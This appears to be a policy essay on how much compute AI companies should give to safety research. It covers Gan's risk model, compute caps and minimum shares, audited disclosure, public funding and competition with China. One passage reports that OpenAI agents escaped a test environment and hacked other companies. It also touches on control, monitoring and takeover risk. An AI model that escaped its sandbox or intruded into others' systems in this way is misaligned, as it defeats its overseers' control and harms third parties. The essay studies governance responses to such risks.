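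A regulator can move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the service they would otherwise have received over the period, or about two months of average service. If the regulator keeps safety's share constant throughout the period, it can raise that share from 5 to 14.8 per cent within this limit, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

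The same sacrifice achieves more if the company makes it early. In the best plan Gan found that draws on customers' compute, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share returns to 5 per cent halfway through capability development. This plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects every later month, and customers lose less because the models they give up are still relatively weak.

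Gan also starts the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, which the same kind of plan reduces to 14 per cent. This looks like a much smaller gain than the drop from 75 to 51, but the plan is equally effective in both cases. The model adds up the danger in each month to get a total hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

The plan cuts the total hazard by nearly half in both cases. The hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the chance drops from 75 to 51 per cent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when the chance drops from 25 to 14 per cent.

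That halving depends on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. The AI Futures Project had judged that strict safety requirements could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore shows what follows if the forecasters are right, but provides no new evidence that they are.

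Some of Gan's other assumptions are less favourable to safety research. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Returns also diminish as customers give up more service. If they give up three times as much, the best plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 51 to 36 per cent. Doubling that amount reduces it only to 30 per cent.

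Gan finds cases in which a larger safety share helps little or even does harm. The main results assume that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues beyond that point, one of the fixed plans leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. If nobody learned anything from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research would increase the risk, because the company would spend more months using AI at each dangerous level.

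Taking the extra safety compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan calculates that capability research is the better source if it uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, Gan thinks the extra safety compute should come from capability research, although the 73 per cent includes free users and some safety work. With the small budget of 11.5 per cent, the best plans that also cut capability research lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

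### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the company had paused its training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare.

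A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026) and later more than 1,300. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

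The letter's signatories did not ask for a slowdown or say what share of research should go to safety. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports the request and would go further, but stresses that it is a call to prepare. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague", which probably helped the organisers attract so many signatures. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but the signatories left others to work out how to create that option.

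### Audited disclosures and a cap

Any rule about safety's share needs a reliable way to measure it. What a company promised is easy to dispute afterwards. OpenAI, for instance, later said its 2023 commitment of 20 per cent had always covered safety work across the company, not just the Superalignment team.

In November 2026, Lifland proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the figures. Dean and Larsen describe how this could work. A company would record every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how long it took. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, the company would convert its chip-hours to a common unit before publishing the totals.

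Companies could start doing this before any government required it. Anthropic has already published one week's figures, though without the outside verification that Lifland wants.

Dean and Larsen would then cap the compute that goes to capabilities research. Their example shows how a company's allocation might change. The figures don't add up to 100 because they are rounded.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
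|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Before the change, the "other" category accounts for about 6 per cent of research compute, which happens to match Anthropic's safety share in July. Afterwards it accounts for 37 per cent, so this company would meet Hinton's demand for a third while using only 11 per cent of its total compute for research in that category. Most of this increase comes from cutting capabilities research by 70 per cent, since the compute for safety and other exempt research grows less than threefold.

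Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details, so the one-year estimate is probably rough.

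A cap on research compute covers more than a limit on large training runs would. Lifland argues that if companies delayed only their training runs, their researchers would keep finding better methods. The next permitted run could then use all of them at once and produce a sudden jump in capability.

### Minimum shares for safety

A government could also set minimums. The most ambitious proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), which suggests that American companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and 25 per cent to safety. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities research and everything else, so safety would get at least five times as much compute as capabilities. Hinton's one-third is modest by that standard. Officials would measure how fast AI was improving and adjust the minimums.

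They offer this as one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier or more. They think the best option in principle is to limit risk itself, such as to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether each company meets the limit. That would still allow a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

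ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants a milder commitment that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain level. The ECI, or Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests of AI models into a single score. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scores 169. Under this proposal, companies would have to give safety 25 per cent of their compute by the time a model reached 205, and more after that.

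The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of building a plant. To choose the score, ptd assumes that AI's danger doubles with every 5 points. At a score of 205, which is 36 points above GPT-6 Astra, AI would be about 150 times as dangerous. The worst AI attack so far arguably cost $3–6 billion, by ptd's account, and 150 times that is $450–900 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl disaster's cost of about $700 billion.

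The analogy is loose, and ptd concedes that the doubling rule is inaccurate. Nuclear companies spend most of their safety money on concrete, pumps and procedures that engineers already understand, while AI companies would have to discover what works. The score may also be too high, since one forecast that ptd cites has AI beating top experts at a score of 210. Even so, ptd thinks that companies might agree to such a commitment and that it could set a precedent for stricter ones.

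Any minimum would also have to specify whether only research counts as safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models. If monitoring added 20 per cent to all of a company's computing, it would take up about 17 per cent of the new total, and the company could meet most of a 25 per cent minimum without doing any more safety research. Monitoring may prevent more harm in the short term than research would, but it does little to solve the problems that Hinton wants researchers to work on.

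By December 2026, companies had committed mainly to delays and outside checks. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. September's White House accord sets no compute aside for safety research.

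### Public money and outside access

Governments could fund more safety research without changing what companies do. Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs should pay for it. A 1 per cent tax on the nearly $1 trillion the world spends each year on AI chips and data centres would raise almost $10 billion, about five times what donors expect to give in 2026. It would cost the companies little, and researchers who depended on it would not have to please a company or a single large donor, though they would have to please a government. The agency awarding the money would also need people who could recognise good proposals, and Coefficient has already struggled to find them.

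Public money could also pay for compute. A shared public cluster with a few thousand chips would let academics run experiments that are not now possible outside the companies, such as in-depth studies of open-weight models or the long, unprofitable trials needed to study deskilling. However, it would not let them examine unreleased models at companies such as OpenAI.

For that, they need access to the companies. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, who would have this access. He compares them to the government supervisors who work in some banks' offices. The evaluators would examine a company's training methods and finished products, and would report incidents. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he listed the idea among five principles for legislation.

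Evaluators mostly check a company's work, so they would not add much research. Academics who want to test their own ideas on the newest models would need a separate programme. That programme might be cheap if most projects needed as little compute as Anthropic's April project.

### Foreign competition

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies might overtake them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's, and that its research lead is only a few months. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

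This argument is convincing for small changes. Moving 5 of 95 units from capability to safety would reduce the advantage in capabilities compute from 3.5 to 3.3. The larger cut in Dean and Larsen's example, from 64 to 19 per cent, would eliminate almost all of that advantage if the Chinese company did not also cut back. Under their 15 per cent cap, the American company would have less capabilities compute than its rival. Parrack also discusses China pooling its compute and American export controls failing, either of which would leave less room for a cap.

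Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack thinks a slower pace might not lose much time, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release after safety failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. None of them can say how large a cut China would match.

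### Relabelled work

A company that had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety would be tempted to label other work as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. Auditors would then not have to decide what each project was for, and the company would have little reason to label valuable capabilities research as safety if its rivals could then read it. But any capability findings in the published work would also reach foreign competitors.

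Westover and Sheffield deal with the same problem by counting doubtful projects as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's figures to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent. That is a large error for a 15 per cent cap, but 21 per cent would still be only about a third of the 64 per cent in their example.

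Auditing also matters for Gan's results. A regulator that commits to a fixed safety share in advance can get the balance badly wrong when safety work also speeds up capability. In Gan's tests, knowing whether safety work had this effect was more useful than knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive.

### Power in the hands of regulators

Limits on AI research would give officials a lot of power over a valuable industry. Brendan McCord, who criticised the employees' letter, argued that progress can come from compute, algorithms, data or the way companies use their models, so a regulator would have nothing stable to regulate. In a passage reproduced by MINT Research, he says he expects officials would rely on "discretion, speed, internal access, and secret evidence".

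Brad Carson replied that the same objection would rule out the emergency powers of the Federal Reserve and the FDA. He thinks officials could use compute thresholds much as nuclear inspectors use limits on enrichment and centrifuges. He also warns that without public oversight the companies would rule by "private authoritarianism". Samuel Hammond, who also defended pacing, expects automated research to make as much progress each day as now takes three to six months. If he is right, ordinary legislation would be far too slow.

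McCord's objection is stronger against some proposals than others. An official who judges whether a company's existential risk is below 1 per cent has wide discretion, and Lifland and colleagues admit that this option is the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A published rule requiring a set share of compute for safety leaves officials less room for favouritism, because competitors and journalists can see whether a company has met it. But someone still has to decide what counts as safety and when to change the required share.

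Congress has not decided how much power to give the government. A Senate draft that would have let it go to court to block dangerous models had stalled by late July. Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's continuing powers and wanted public disclosure of risks, while Senator Maria Cantwell wanted government experts to lead the testing.

### Whether a share is the right target

A company can meet a spending target without making its models safer. It could also raise its safety share by cutting capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, or put all the extra compute into interpretability and none into neglected problems. More fundamentally, Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small, and thinks Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If nobody finds a way to control a superintelligent AI in time, a company that devotes half its compute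 to safety could still lose control.

A limit on risk would avoid these problems if anyone could measure risk well enough. Anthropic's inconclusive tests suggest that nobody can yet. Compute is much easier to measure, so Lifland and colleagues propose starting with simple rules about compute and moving to risk limits once there are enough skilled assessors.

A minimum safety share would be more useful if companies also reported what the compute had achieved. Gan suggests measuring how much particular safety work reduces the assessed danger, instead of counting papers or evaluations. A regulator could then lower the minimum if extra compute was achieving little, or raise it if researchers lacked the chips to run promising experiments.
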